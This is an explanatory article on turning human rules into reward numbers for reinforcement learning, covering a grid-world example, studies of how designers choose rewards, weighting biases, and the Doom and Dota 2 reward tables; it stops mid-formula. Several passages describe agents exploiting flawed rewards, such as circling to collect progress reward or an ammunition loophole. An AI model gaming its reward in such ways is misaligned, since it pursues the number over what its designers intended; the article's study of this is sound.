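# Turning human rules into reward numbers: how the numbers go wrong and what that does to the trained agent

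## What a hand-written reward is and why its numbers are guesses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numeric reward as it can. Researchers use it to train programs that play video games, control robots and, more recently, write code or solve mathematics problems. Some tasks come with a ready-made reward, such as the score in an arcade game. For many others, a person has to write the reward, deciding which events raise or lower it and by how much. They usually start with rules in words, such as "pick up ammunition" or "do not lose health", and have to turn each rule into a number.

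### A small game

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a teaching tool for undergraduates, includes a game small enough to work through by hand. The board is five squares by five. The agent, the program that learns, starts in the top-left corner and moves one square up, down, left or right at each step. The goal is in the bottom-right corner, and there are two walls and two pits on the way. An episode is one play of the game, which ends when the agent reaches the goal or falls into a pit. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which in this game is a direction for every square.

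The reward function is the rule that gives the agent a number after each step. Jueng's gives +10 for reaching the goal, −10 for falling into a pit and −0.1 for any other step. The shortest safe route takes eight steps, seven at −0.1 and the last at +10, for a total of 9.3.

Training usually maximises something slightly different from that plain total. It maximises the return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

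G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward for step t, counting from zero, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. Jueng sets γ to 0.95. At the start, the +10 at the end of the route is therefore worth 10 × 0.95⁷, or about 6.98. The step penalties add up to about 0.60, which leaves a return of 6.38. Discounting takes about 3.0 off the value of the goal, five times as much as the step penalties do, although few people reading the game's rules would think of the discount factor as one of its rewards.

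As a rough guide, rewards more than 1/(1−γ) steps away hardly affect a choice. This effective horizon is 20 steps when γ is 0.95 and 100 steps when γ is 0.99. When Jueng set γ to 0, so that only the next reward counted, the agent never learned to reach the goal.

The designer wants this agent to reach the goal and stay out of the pits. That is the true task measure, as distinct from the reward used in training. The rules of the game determine this measure, but not whether the penalty should be 10 or 2 for a pit, or 0.1 or 0.5 for a step.

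### Why designers add rewards

A designer could avoid most of these choices by rewarding only the final outcome, say 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Such a sparse reward leaves little room for error about what the task is, but an agent may learn nothing from it. At first the agent acts roughly at random, and every episode gets the same reward until one succeeds, so the learning algorithm has no basis for distinguishing good actions from bad ones. On a board of 25 squares, a random walk reaches the goal fairly soon, and the value of the goal then spreads back towards the start by about one square per visit.

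Training an agent on the score alone is harder in larger games. In *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lample and Chaplot (2016) trained an agent to play the shooting game Doom from the pixels on the screen. The score was the number of kills minus the number of suicides. To score once, the agent had to explore the map, find an enemy, aim, and hit it with a slow rocket. If the score had been the only reward, almost all of the agent's stored experience would have had a reward of zero. The few other rewards would have come long after the actions responsible, with no indication of which actions had mattered.

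Language models have the same problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which a model with 14 billion parameters tried to fix bugs in real software. This type of training compares several attempts at one bug and makes the better ones more likely, which it can't do if every attempt scores zero. Only about 5% of the attempts passed any test, and the average reward was no higher after 146 training steps than after 16.

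The usual remedy is a shaping reward, an extra reward for intermediate events that should help the agent learn. In the notation of Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, the agent trains on

r′ = r + F

where r is the original reward and F is the shaping reward. Lample and Chaplot did this in Doom, with small rewards and penalties for events such as picking up items and losing health. For language models, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses edit distance, which gives partial credit for an output that comes close to the target sequence.

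Hu and colleagues tested simple shaping rewards in the cart-pole task, where an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for at most 200 steps. The original reward is −1 if the pole falls and 0 otherwise. The helpful shaping reward added 0.1 whenever the agent pushed in the direction that straightens the pole. In the version of the task with a fixed set of pushes, a standard learning algorithm levelled off at about 170 steps without this shaping reward and came close to 200 with it. They also tested a harmful shaping reward, which subtracted 0.1 whenever the pole's lean got smaller. Agents that simply added it to the original reward performed poorly throughout training.

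Rewarding intermediate steps doesn't always get learning started either. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a small language model a path-finding puzzle that it never solved. Two of the methods they tried reward each step according to how much it raises the chance of success. Since no attempt succeeded, that chance stayed at zero and so did the rewards. They then estimated the chances with stronger models that could solve the puzzle. This gave at least half of the steps nonzero rewards, but the small model still failed to learn. Mixing suitable easier puzzles into the training data did work.

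A hand-written shaping reward avoids the first of these difficulties because the agent receives it for an event whether or not success follows. This is also its main danger, since an agent rewarded for each box of ammunition gets that reward even in games it loses. Whether this distracts it from winning depends on how much a box is worth relative to everything else.

### Where the numbers come from

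For most tasks, designers have nowhere to look up such values. Hu and colleagues point out that a designer working on Doom has to put a value on picking up an object, shooting, losing health and losing ammunition, with no instructions on which values are appropriate. The designer will most probably have to try many versions of the reward function before getting an agent that plays well, and a designer who is not an expert at Doom may also start from poor rules. They write that turning rules into numbers is "often subjective and may introduce human cognitive bias". They suggest correcting for this by having the algorithm learn how much weight to give each shaping reward.

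Hu and colleagues assert the bias without measuring it. No human designers take part in their experiments. They chose the shaping rewards themselves, using ones that were helpful, deliberately harmful, random, or borrowed from another paper. The experiments show that bad shaping rewards hurt learning, but not that people tend to write bad ones, or that their mistakes lean in a particular direction. Bias means the last of these, since a designer with no information can pick a wrong number without being biased.

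The weaker claim, that the numbers are guesses, has better support. Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed published reward functions for self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They observe that the correct reward function is rarely clear in practice, and they found no research on how to measure whether one serves people's interests better than another. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) still describes designing rewards by trial and error as laborious and error-prone, even for experts.

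Studies of human designers give mixed evidence on the stronger claim. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, found that most of the experts they observed wrote a reward function that failed to encode a simple task, partly because the experts judged how good each situation was on its own, while the algorithm adds rewards up over time. But Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, found that people without AI training specified rewards about as accurately as goals, although the researchers had expected goals to be easier. The tasks were simpler than balancing half a dozen competing events in Doom, and the test was fairly lenient, since a reward function passed if the intended behaviour was among the best behaviours under it.

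Part of the difficulty probably lies in turning words into numbers, whoever does it, and may have little to do with human psychology. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) asked a language model to write reward functions for three tasks: setting pandemic lockdown rules, dosing insulin and driving on a highway. Even when the model was given an extremely detailed description of the desired reward, the function it wrote was often no better aligned with that reward than one written with no description.

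### Three kinds of error

A scale error is a reward that is too large or too small relative to the other rewards, or to what the learning algorithm can handle. Lample and Chaplot's early Doom agents fired constantly. A penalty for using ammunition did not help, because the agents kept firing when it was small and never fired when it was big.

A reward has a timing error when it arrives, repeats or is discounted in a way that favours the wrong behaviour. Knox and colleagues describe a common case in which an agent moves in circles, collecting a reward for progress on every lap and never reaching its destination.

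A salience error comes from rewarding the events people notice while missing or double-counting what matters. In another example from Knox and colleagues, a driving reward that includes progress but not passenger comfort may produce a car that accelerates and brakes hard. A reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs counts the same damage twice.

The categories overlap somewhat. Counting damage twice, for instance, has much the same effect as setting its penalty too high. They are still worth separating because they need different fixes. A designer can reduce a number that is too large, but has to add a missing event to the list, because resizing the existing rewards won't account for it.

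### Two kinds of harm

Any of these errors can do harm in two ways. The best policy under the reward may be the wrong policy, so that even an agent that learns perfectly will do the wrong thing. Or the best policy may still be the right one, but the agent fails to learn it. A reward function is valid if its best policy is also best by the true task measure, so only the first kind of harm makes it invalid.

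Jueng produces both kinds in the grid game by changing a single number, the reward for falling into a pit. With that reward at +5 instead of −10, the agent ended up in a pit in all ten training runs. It is tempting to conclude that the reward now favours pits, and Jueng admits to having read the result that way at first. The arithmetic says otherwise. The nearest pit is four steps from the start, so going there returns

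−0.1 × (1 + γ + γ²) + 5γ³ ≈ 4.0

while the route to the goal still returns 6.38. The best policy has not changed. The agent misses it because the pits are closer and end the episode, so it rarely gets far enough to find out what the goal is worth.

With the pit at +20, the same sum gives 16.86. Falling into the pit is now the best policy, and the agent again learned to do so in all ten runs. The best policy changes at a pit reward of about 7.77, where the two returns are equal. This threshold also depends on the discount factor. Without discounting, the route to the goal returns 9.3 and the route to the pit returns the pit reward minus 0.3, so the threshold is 9.6. A pit reward of 8 is therefore valid without discounting but invalid with γ at 0.95.

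Designers often have to trade one harm against the other. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes the two extremes: a reward that is easy to optimise but poorly aligned with what the designer wants, and a reward that is well aligned but too sparse to learn from. Adding shaping rewards makes a design less sparse but risks changing which policy is best. An extra reward can also make learning worse, as with the pit at +5, where it ruined the training without changing the best policy.

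Poor learning and a flawed reward look the same from the outside. Jueng could separate them because a short program can compute the best policy for a board of 25 squares exactly, which is infeasible for Doom or for driving in traffic. In larger tasks the return can still help. If an agent behaves badly and gets a lower return than some better behaviour would have, the learning has failed. Yet only three of the eight driving papers with shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues examined closely reported the return, so it is hard to tell how much poor learning and how much the reward contributed to frequent collisions. The distinction matters because more exploration could in principle rescue the agent with the pit at +5, but not with the pit at +20, where going into the pit gives the highest return.

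## How people choose reward numbers, and the biases that enter

Booth and colleagues studied how people choose reward numbers by watching 30 people do it for a game small enough that the result could be checked. The participants, most of them PhD students, came from four US research universities and had training in reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to train an agent to play the game, choosing the reward function, the learning algorithm and the algorithm's settings. They talked aloud as they worked, and an experimenter took notes.

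The game, Hungry Thirsty, is played on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent can move one square, eat or drink. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. At each step it has a 0.1 probability of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The true task measure is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

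The reward depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty, so a reward function consisted of four numbers. Booth and colleagues write them in the order [hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither]. Copying the true task measure gives [0, 0, 1, 1], and every available algorithm could learn from that. Yet 97% of participants added shaping, although they could have entered those four numbers and spent the rest of the hour on the algorithm.

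### Valid in easy layouts, invalid in hard ones

Booth and colleagues checked each submitted reward function by computing its best policy directly, so that poor learning could not affect the result. They then compared how long this policy kept the agent fed with how long the best policy under [0, 0, 1, 1] did. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 reward functions (83%) were valid. With food and water in opposite corners, the hardest layout, only 14 (47%) were. The first 12 participants worked on a six-by-six grid, but the researchers switched to a four-by-four grid after seeing people struggle. In the hardest layout, 4 of the 12 reward functions for the larger grid were valid, compared with 10 of the 18 for the smaller one.

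Some of these failures may come from the set-up. The layout changed at random whenever a participant trained a new agent, so someone who trained four agents had about a one-in-five chance of never seeing food and water in opposite corners. The researchers also offered a $10 bonus for the ten agents with the best cumulative performance, which gave participants a reason to add shaping, since it helps many algorithms learn this game faster. Still, the task was to write a reward that worked in every layout. It was also much easier than most reward design, because participants had only four numbers to set and knew the true task measure.

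### Ranking situations instead of adding up rewards

The participants' comments suggest why so many rewards failed. Participants often tuned their rewards too closely to one algorithm, and 83% of them ranked the four situations by how good each seemed and assigned numbers in that order. Only about 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate or that the agent spends more time in some situations than in others. Part of the process was guesswork. One participant set the worst situation to −1 and the best to 1, and said of a number in between, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value".

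Participant P25 submitted [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. The lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, by Knox, a co-author of the study, match these numbers to P25's remarks that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and "being not thirsty is better than being not hungry". This ranking is reasonable, since a thirsty agent cannot eat, but the best policy under these numbers is to stay at the water and drink forever.

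The sums come out this way when food and water are in opposite corners of the small grid, nine steps apart, though Booth and colleagues do not say which layout they had in mind. An agent that has just drunk walks nine steps to the food, eats until it gets thirsty, which takes ten steps on average, then walks nine steps back and drinks again. The table shows how those 29 steps divide up and their undiscounted value. It also includes the reward chosen by another participant, P23.

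| Situation | Steps | True task measure | P25 | P23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 9 | 0 | −1.0 | −0.05 |
| Only hungry | 10 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Only thirsty | 1 | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 9 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Total for the trip** | 29 | 10 | 2.65 | 14.05 |
| **Total for drinking instead** | 29 | 0 | 8.7 | 14.5 |

These totals overstate the value of the trip because they assume that the agent reaches the food before it gets thirsty. It does so only about 39% of the time over nine steps, and otherwise it has to turn back without eating. Under P25's numbers, even a successful trip is worth less than a third of what the agent gets by staying at the water.

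Lowering the reward for being only hungry from 0.3 to 0 would not be enough, even though the agent can collect that reward at every step by drinking. Drinking would then total 0, but the trip would total −0.35 because the agent still loses 9 on the walk back. Being hungry and thirsty may well be the worst of the four situations, but the agent has to pass through it to keep feeding itself. One participant noticed this during the session and concluded that the penalty on the way back to the water was too large.

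Distance matters because the agent loses reward at every step of the walk. If the food is only three steps from the water, a successful trip takes 17 steps and gives 6.85 under P25's numbers, compared with 5.1 for drinking. Distance also affected P23's reward, which Booth and colleagues found valid with food and water in adjacent corners and invalid with them in opposite corners. Knowing that rewards accumulate is of little use unless the designer also adds them up. P23 was one of the few participants who talked about accumulation, and had warned that a positive reward for being only hungry would keep the agent at the water, but P23's reward still gives 0.5 for that situation.

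Booth and colleagues conclude that neglecting accumulation was the main cause of the invalid rewards. They base this on a qualitative analysis of the transcripts and do not compare failure rates between participants who ranked situations and those who did not. At least nine of the 25 people who ranked must still have written a reward that was valid in the hardest layout, since 14 rewards were valid there and only five people did not rank.

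Still, this is closer to a bias than to random error, because it pushes designers in one direction. Someone who ranks situations will tend to give a good number to a halfway situation, and if the agent can remain there, it receives that number again at every step. Knox asks in slides whether the word "reward" itself harms reward design, and lists the corresponding terms in other fields. Several, such as fitness in evolutionary algorithms and utility in economics, refer to the total and have no counterpart for the single step. Whether a different word would lead to better numbers is untested.

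### Biases in setting weights

Booth and colleagues counted invalid rewards, but they did not measure whether particular numbers tend to come out too high or too low. Researchers in decision analysis have measured this for a related task. A person choosing an apartment, for example, scores each one on attributes such as rent and commuting distance, and gives each attribute a weight. The value of option a is then

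v(a) = w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a)

where vᵢ(a) is the option's score on attribute i and wᵢ is the weight of that attribute. Many reward functions have the same form, with events or measurements in place of attributes.

The people in these experiments were weighing things like apartments, transport and exam results, not writing reward code, so the findings apply to reward design only by analogy. In both tasks, a person judges how important something is and writes down a number. But a weight in decision analysis expresses what somebody wants, whereas the right shaping reward for a box of ammunition depends on how much ammunition helps to win, which is a fact about the game. A decision-maker also applies the weights once to a short list of options, while training searches a vast number of policies for the one with the highest total and is more likely to find one that benefits from a bad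 weight.

**Range.** Suppose a buyer scores cars on price, from 0 for the most expensive on the list to 10 for the cheapest. If the gap between those two prices is $200 instead of $10,000, the same ten points represent much less money, so the weight on price should shrink in proportion. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the range and found that people adjusted their weights less than the theory requires with both weighting methods tested.

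They also introduced an index of range sensitivity, which is 1 when people fully adjust their weights to the range and 0 when they don't adjust them at all. Monat (2009) reports in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* that the index ranged from 0.17 to 0.75 in their experiments, with a mean of 0.34, and lists a later study with the same mean. In five of six experiments by Beattie and Baron, the range had no effect on the weights. However, Monat also lists a 1990 study that found relatively high sensitivity.

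How much people adjust their weights to an attribute's range depends heavily on how the researcher asks for them. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods in two experiments. According to Monat, the index was only 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 when they rated the swing from the worst to the best level of each attribute, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when they made explicit trade-offs between attributes. A designer who decides that health matters a lot and types in a number is doing something very like direct rating, the least sensitive of these methods.

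Monat gives an example of three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The cheapest car beats the others only on price, and the most expensive is best on everything else. When each attribute is rescaled to run from 0 to 10, the cheapest car scores 7.0 and the most expensive 3.0, even though their prices differ by only $200. If the weights are fully corrected for the narrow price range, the scores become 1.8 and 8.2. With the partial correction that corresponds to an index of 0.62, the cheapest car still wins, by about 5.1 to 4.9. Monat acknowledges that low sensitivity to range often doesn't change the final choice. It does harm when the options are close together on an attribute with a large weight.

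The error may come from the people or from the method. Monat argues that people have a stable sense of how important price is, and that the mistake is stretching the scale to fit the options on the list. He would set the ends of the scale from the buyer's wider experience and leave the weights unchanged. Von Nitzsch and Weber's results give this idea little support, because weights based on an intuitive range were no better than weights elicited over other ranges.

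The problem carries over most directly to designers who rescale their measurements to a 0-to-1 range before weighting them. If an agent's health varies by 100 points on one map and by 10 on another, the weight on health after rescaling should be ten times smaller on the second map. A reward per health point avoids this adjustment, but it can give health more influence than the designer intended. Suppose a designer thinks health matters twice as much as ammunition and sets the rewards to 2 per health point and 1 per bullet. If health varies over a range ten times as wide as ammunition does, it can change the total reward by twenty times as much.

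The way a person divides up a list of attributes also affects the weights. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight attributes for the same three objectives, divided into three, four, five or six attributes in total. Objectives described in more detail received significantly more total weight. This happened with several weighting techniques, though somewhat less with those that derived the weights from judgments of whole options. The researchers attributed this to salience, since an attribute listed separately is easier to notice and bring to mind.

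In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (2007), Jacobi and Hobbs conjecture a different mechanism, in which people start by giving every item on a list the same weight and then adjust too little. Suppose a Doom designer cares equally about killing enemies, exploring and surviving, so each should get a third of the weight. If the designer lists survival as health, armour and ammunition, there are five items, and equal weights would give survival 60%. Adjusting halfway back towards a third would leave it at about 47%. No event counts twice, and each of the three survival numbers may look modest on its own. Reward numbers also don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a designer can add an item without reducing the others.

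People who estimate a number tend to stay too close to the value they started from, which psychologists call anchoring. Rezaei and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation* with 146 students in Tehran, who weighed cost, time, comfort and environmental friendliness for a trip across the city. Each student used three methods in random order. In one they gave the least important attribute 10 points and worked upwards, and in another they gave the most important attribute 100 points and worked downwards. In the third, which the researchers expected to reduce anchoring, they compared every attribute with both the most and the least important one.

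Among the 108 students who named the same most and least important attributes in the upward and downward methods, the most important attribute got an average weight of 0.420 with the upward method and 0.362 with the downward one. The least important attribute averaged 0.068 and 0.128. The most important attribute therefore had about six times the weight of the least important under the upward method, but less than three times under the downward one. Rezaei and colleagues argue that both methods make the weights too similar, giving too little to the most important attributes.

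The effect is smaller in a procedure that asks for trade-offs. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) had 336 people compare apartments by rent, commuting distance and distance to the shops. Each person's most important attribute got an average weight of 0.592 when it was the reference point for the comparisons, and 0.553 when the least important attribute was. The middle attribute's average weight rose from 0.272 to 0.331. For one participant the difference was much larger, with the middle attribute's weight differing by 0.655 between the two reference points.

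Some reward designers will set the reward for winning first and work down to the small events, and others will start with a small penalty per step and work up. If anchoring works the same way for them, those who start with the reward for winning will set their shaping rewards too close to it. But applying anchoring to reward design is a guess, and a designer who thinks in powers of ten may behave quite differently from a student distributing points.

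Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, review these weighting biases and class all of them as difficult to correct, meaning that they tend to persist despite explanation, training and tools. Some other errors of judgment disappear once a person sees the logic. For instance, most people who rate two events together as more probable than one of them alone readily accept that this is impossible. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt advise against asking people for importance directly, such as by having them distribute 100 points, and warn that even methods that draw attention to the range may not remove range insensitivity. They also note criticism of how researchers set up the splitting experiments, so the evidence for that bias is less secure than the number of weighting techniques that show it might suggest.

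Of the other biases in the review, the proxy bias seems the most relevant to shaping. People give more weight to a stand-in than to the thing it stands for. For example, they may give more weight to the tonnes of pollutants a power plant emits than they would to the resulting harm to health. Most shaping rewards are for stand-ins. In Doom, for instance, ammunition matters only because it helps the agent win. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt also describe biases that come from what people want the analysis to show. A decision-maker may put extra weight on the attributes that favour an option they already prefer. A designer with a favourite style of play could do the same, although neither the review nor Booth and colleagues' study tests this.

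### Rewarding an agent as it learns

In some systems a person rewards the agent while it is acting. This is closer to reward design than choosing an apartment is, because the numbers go straight into a learning algorithm. But the person is reacting to behaviour they can see, whereas someone writing a reward function has to decide the rules beforehand.

*Teachable robots* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2008) examined whether the rewards people give are the kind that reinforcement learning algorithms expect. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) describes the experiment. Eighteen people trained Sophie, a simulated robot in a kitchen, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. Trainers could use the mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1 at any moment. They could also click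 on an object to show that the reward was about it, but the learning algorithm ignored this and treated all rewards alike.

On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Most trainers already leaned towards praise in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, so her improvement does not explain this. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to encourage the robot, and some said in interviews that it would learn better from positive feedback. Alternatively, trainers may have given up on criticism because Sophie showed no immediate reaction to a negative reward and they thought she was ignoring it. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Under the second one, the excess of praise would be due more to the robot's design than to the people training it.

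A surplus of praise can cause the same trouble as P25's numbers. If the average step brings a positive reward, an agent that adds up rewards over a long horizon may collect more by continuing than by finishing the task. Sophie was largely protected from this because her discount factor was 0.75, which gives an effective horizon of about four steps. All but one of the trainers taught her to bake the cake. With a discount factor of 0.99, the result might have been worse.

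Trainers also rewarded things that had not happened yet. The instructions described the rewards as feedback, but 15 of the 18 people rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf. Sophie had not yet done anything useful with it, so the reward can only have meant something like "use this next". Eight people gave fewer than half of their object-specific rewards to the object Sophie had used last. The algorithm could not treat a reward as advice about the next action, so it credited the reward to whatever Sophie had just done, even if that was only turning to face the shelf.

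The trainers also changed their behaviour during the session. Rewards per action rose over the first three quarters, although the researchers had expected feedback to decline. In interviews, trainers said they gave more feedback because they had realised it was working. Many also stopped attaching rewards to objects once they noticed that it made no difference. A written reward function stays the same unless someone edits it, so neither of these changes has an exact counterpart in reward code.

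The tendency to judge each moment on its own also appears outside the Hungry Thirsty study. As Booth and colleagues point out, Knox and Stone found in 2015 that non-experts who give live feedback also largely ignore how rewards accumulate. The same short-sightedness therefore appears both in people with no training in the field and in people who know the definition of return. This makes it harder to attribute the Hungry Thirsty results to the oddities of one small game, though the two groups were doing different tasks.

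Part of the remedy for live rewards was to give people a direct way to express what they meant. For a second user study, reported in another paper titled *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) modified the robot so that trainers could guide its next action as well as reward its last one. The robot learned significantly better on several measures.

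## Choosing which events earn reward

A designer has to decide which events earn or lose reward before setting the size of each reward or penalty. Each rule usually becomes something the program can detect. "Pick up ammunition" becomes a reward for a rise in the bullet count, and "do not lose health" becomes a penalty for a fall in the health count. Salience errors arise at this step, for example when the designer rewards a visible event instead of the goal.

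### Lists for Doom

The Doom score is kills minus suicides. Lample and Chaplot added a reward for picking up health, weapons or ammunition, a penalty for losing health to enemies or lava, and a penalty for shooting. Kills and suicides are outcomes because they make up the score. The other events are means, which matter only if they lead to more kills or fewer suicides.

This list includes no reward for exploring the map, although an agent that stays put meets few enemies. When Lample and Chaplot trained a single network for the whole game, it tended to wait in one area for enemies to arrive, which players call camping. They then used two networks, one for fighting and one for moving around. The second network earned reward for picking up items, lost reward for walking on lava, and got a small reward in proportion to the distance it had moved since the last step. With the distance reward,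 it explored faster and stopped turning in circles. But distance is only a proxy for exploration, and an agent could also earn this reward by running up and down one corridor.

Some bad behaviour comes from what an agent fails to recognise and has little to do with which events earn reward. Lample and Chaplot's agents fired constantly, and no ammunition penalty stopped them. Lample and Chaplot suspected that the agents could not tell when an enemy was in view. An agent with that problem can only shoot blindly or not at all, whatever the penalty. They therefore also trained the network to predict whether an enemy was on the screen, and performance improved dramatically in every scenario they tried.

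Much the same list is still in use. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *Gunner*, give +10 for a kill, −10 for a death and −12 for a suicide, with small amounts for items, injuries, shots and distance. They also score a match as kills minus suicides, so being killed by an enemy doesn't directly lower the score. An agent that kills one enemy and is then killed by an enemy gains a point in the score, but its training rewards for the two events cancel out. This could make agents more cautious than the score warrants. Sun and Zhang were comparing learning algorithms, not reward lists, so their results don't show whether it did.

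In *Training Agent for First-Person Shooter Game with Actor-Critic Curriculum Learning*, Wu and Tian (2017) gave the agent +1 for a kill, −1 for a death and −0.05 for each point of health lost. An agent that dies after losing all 100 points of health therefore loses 5 for the health and 1 for the death. That cancels the reward from six kills, although the kill and death rewards are equal in size.

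Their ammunition rewards have a different flaw. The agent loses 0.04 for each unit it uses and gains 0.15 for each unit it picks up, so an agent that fires at a wall and then collects replacements gains a net 0.11 per unit. Health does not have this problem, because the agent loses 0.05 for each point of damage and gains only 0.04 for each point it recovers.

The trained agents did not exploit the ammunition loophole, and in fact seldom picked up ammunition even when they had none left. Wu and Tian point out that this matters less because a player who dies returns with fresh ammunition. Their agent won its track of a 2016 Doom competition with 559 points, against 413 for Lample and Chaplot's agent in second place. A reward list with a double-counted death and a loophole can evidently still produce a strong player, at least when the rest of the training is good.

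A shorter list avoids some of these problems. Bhatti, Nardelli and colleagues (2016), in *Playing Doom with SLAM-Augmented Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used only two events:

R = Δh/100 + Δk

Here Δh is the change in health since the last step, and Δk is 1 if the agent has just eliminated an opponent and 0 otherwise. The reward weights lost and recovered health equally, so an injury and the recovery from it cancel out. Bhatti and colleagues call this health reward zero-sum and chose it so that the agent would not protect its health at the expense of eliminating opponents.

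Without discounting, the health rewards over an episode add up to the final health minus the starting health, divided by 100. An agent that goes from full health to death loses exactly 1, the value of one kill, no matter how often it gets hurt and heals in between. An agent that hides and keeps full health earns 0, while one that kills two opponents and then dies earns 1. Bhatti and colleagues did not test this against a lopsided health reward, so only the arithmetic supports it.

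Health can also count twice when it is the whole point of the task. *ViZDoom* (2016), which introduced the software behind all these Doom experiments, includes a maze with an acid floor that slowly drains the agent's health. During training the agent got 100 for each medical kit and −100 for each vial of poison, but neither counted towards its final score. Aitchison (2019), in *Optimal Use of Experience in First Person Shooter Environments*, kept these rewards for a similar maze and added the change in health, so the agent was rewarded once for picking up a kit and again for the health it restored.

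Suppose a health kit restores 25 points. Picking it up earns an injured agent 125 in reward and an agent at full health 100, so the agent has little reason to save it. If only the change in health counted, an unneeded kit would earn nothing. Aitchison was studying how often to update the network and did not test the effect of the extra reward.

### The Dota 2 reward table

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) gives the full reward table for a much larger game. Dota 2 has two teams of five players, and each player controls a character called a hero. A team wins by destroying the ancient, a building in the other team's base. Along the way, heroes destroy towers and barracks, and collect gold and experience by killing enemy heroes and small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 of the agent's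 steps. OpenAI Five, the system trained with this table, beat the world champions in April 2019.

The true task measure was the chance of winning against professionals. The team chose the other events at the start of the project, from its members' knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes later. OpenAI (2018) described the reward as mostly "metrics humans track to decide how they're doing", such as net worth, kills and deaths. Choosing events this way risks salience errors, because players track what the game displays, and several of those figures overlap. The table shows the main entries.

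| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Enemy ancient losing all its health | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an outermost tower | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives its holder | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
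| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who gets the kill |
| Last hit (the blow that kills a creep) | −0.16 | The hero who lands it |
| Each unit of gold gained | 0.006 | The hero who gains it |
| Each unit of experience gained | 0.002 | The hero who gains it |
| Gaining or losing all health | ±2 | The hero concerned |

The −0.6 for killing an enemy hero offsets part of the reward for the large amounts of gold and experience that a kill brings. If a kill brought 300 gold and 200 experience, for example, the gold would earn 1.8 and the experience 0.4, and the deduction would reduce the total from 2.2 to a net reward of 1.6. Last hits also carry a deduction, of 0.16. Berner and colleagues put the total for a last hit at about 0.4 after this deduction, so the gold and experience alone are worth about 0.56.

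*Dota Reward Function*, which the team posted in 2018 under the username dfarhi, has an earlier version of the table that lists the last hit at +0.16 instead of −0.16. With the same gold and experience, the total reward for a last hit would be about 0.72, or 80% more than in the later table. Neither document explains the difference, which could be a deliberate change or an error in one of them. A positive reward for last hits did not guarantee skill at them. In June 2018 a professional commentator judged OpenAI Five to be about as good at last hits as the median player.

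Winning earns more than destroying a barracks, even though the win itself earns only 5 and a barracks earns 6. A team can win only by destroying the ancient, which earns another 5 as the ancient loses its health, for a total of 10. The total was the same in dfarhi's version, which split it into three parts. A team also can't farm buildings for reward, because each one can be destroyed only once.

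The last column of the table matters as much as the numbers. An outermost tower gives 2.25 to each of five heroes, or 11.25 in total, while a death subtracts 1 from one hero's reward. For the team, a tower is worth about eleven deaths rather than 2.25.

Other entries show how much can depend on the exact definition of an event. An agent earns reward for gaining gold but loses none for spending it, since that would penalize every purchase. For buildings, two-thirds of the reward comes gradually as the building loses health, and the rest comes when it falls. An outermost tower thus gives 1.5 for the damage and 0.75 for its destruction. Damage and destruction are separate events on the list, but the designers divided a fixed total between them, so the reward is not counted twice.

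Health follows a curve. For a hero with a fraction x of its full health, the health score is

(x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴) / 2

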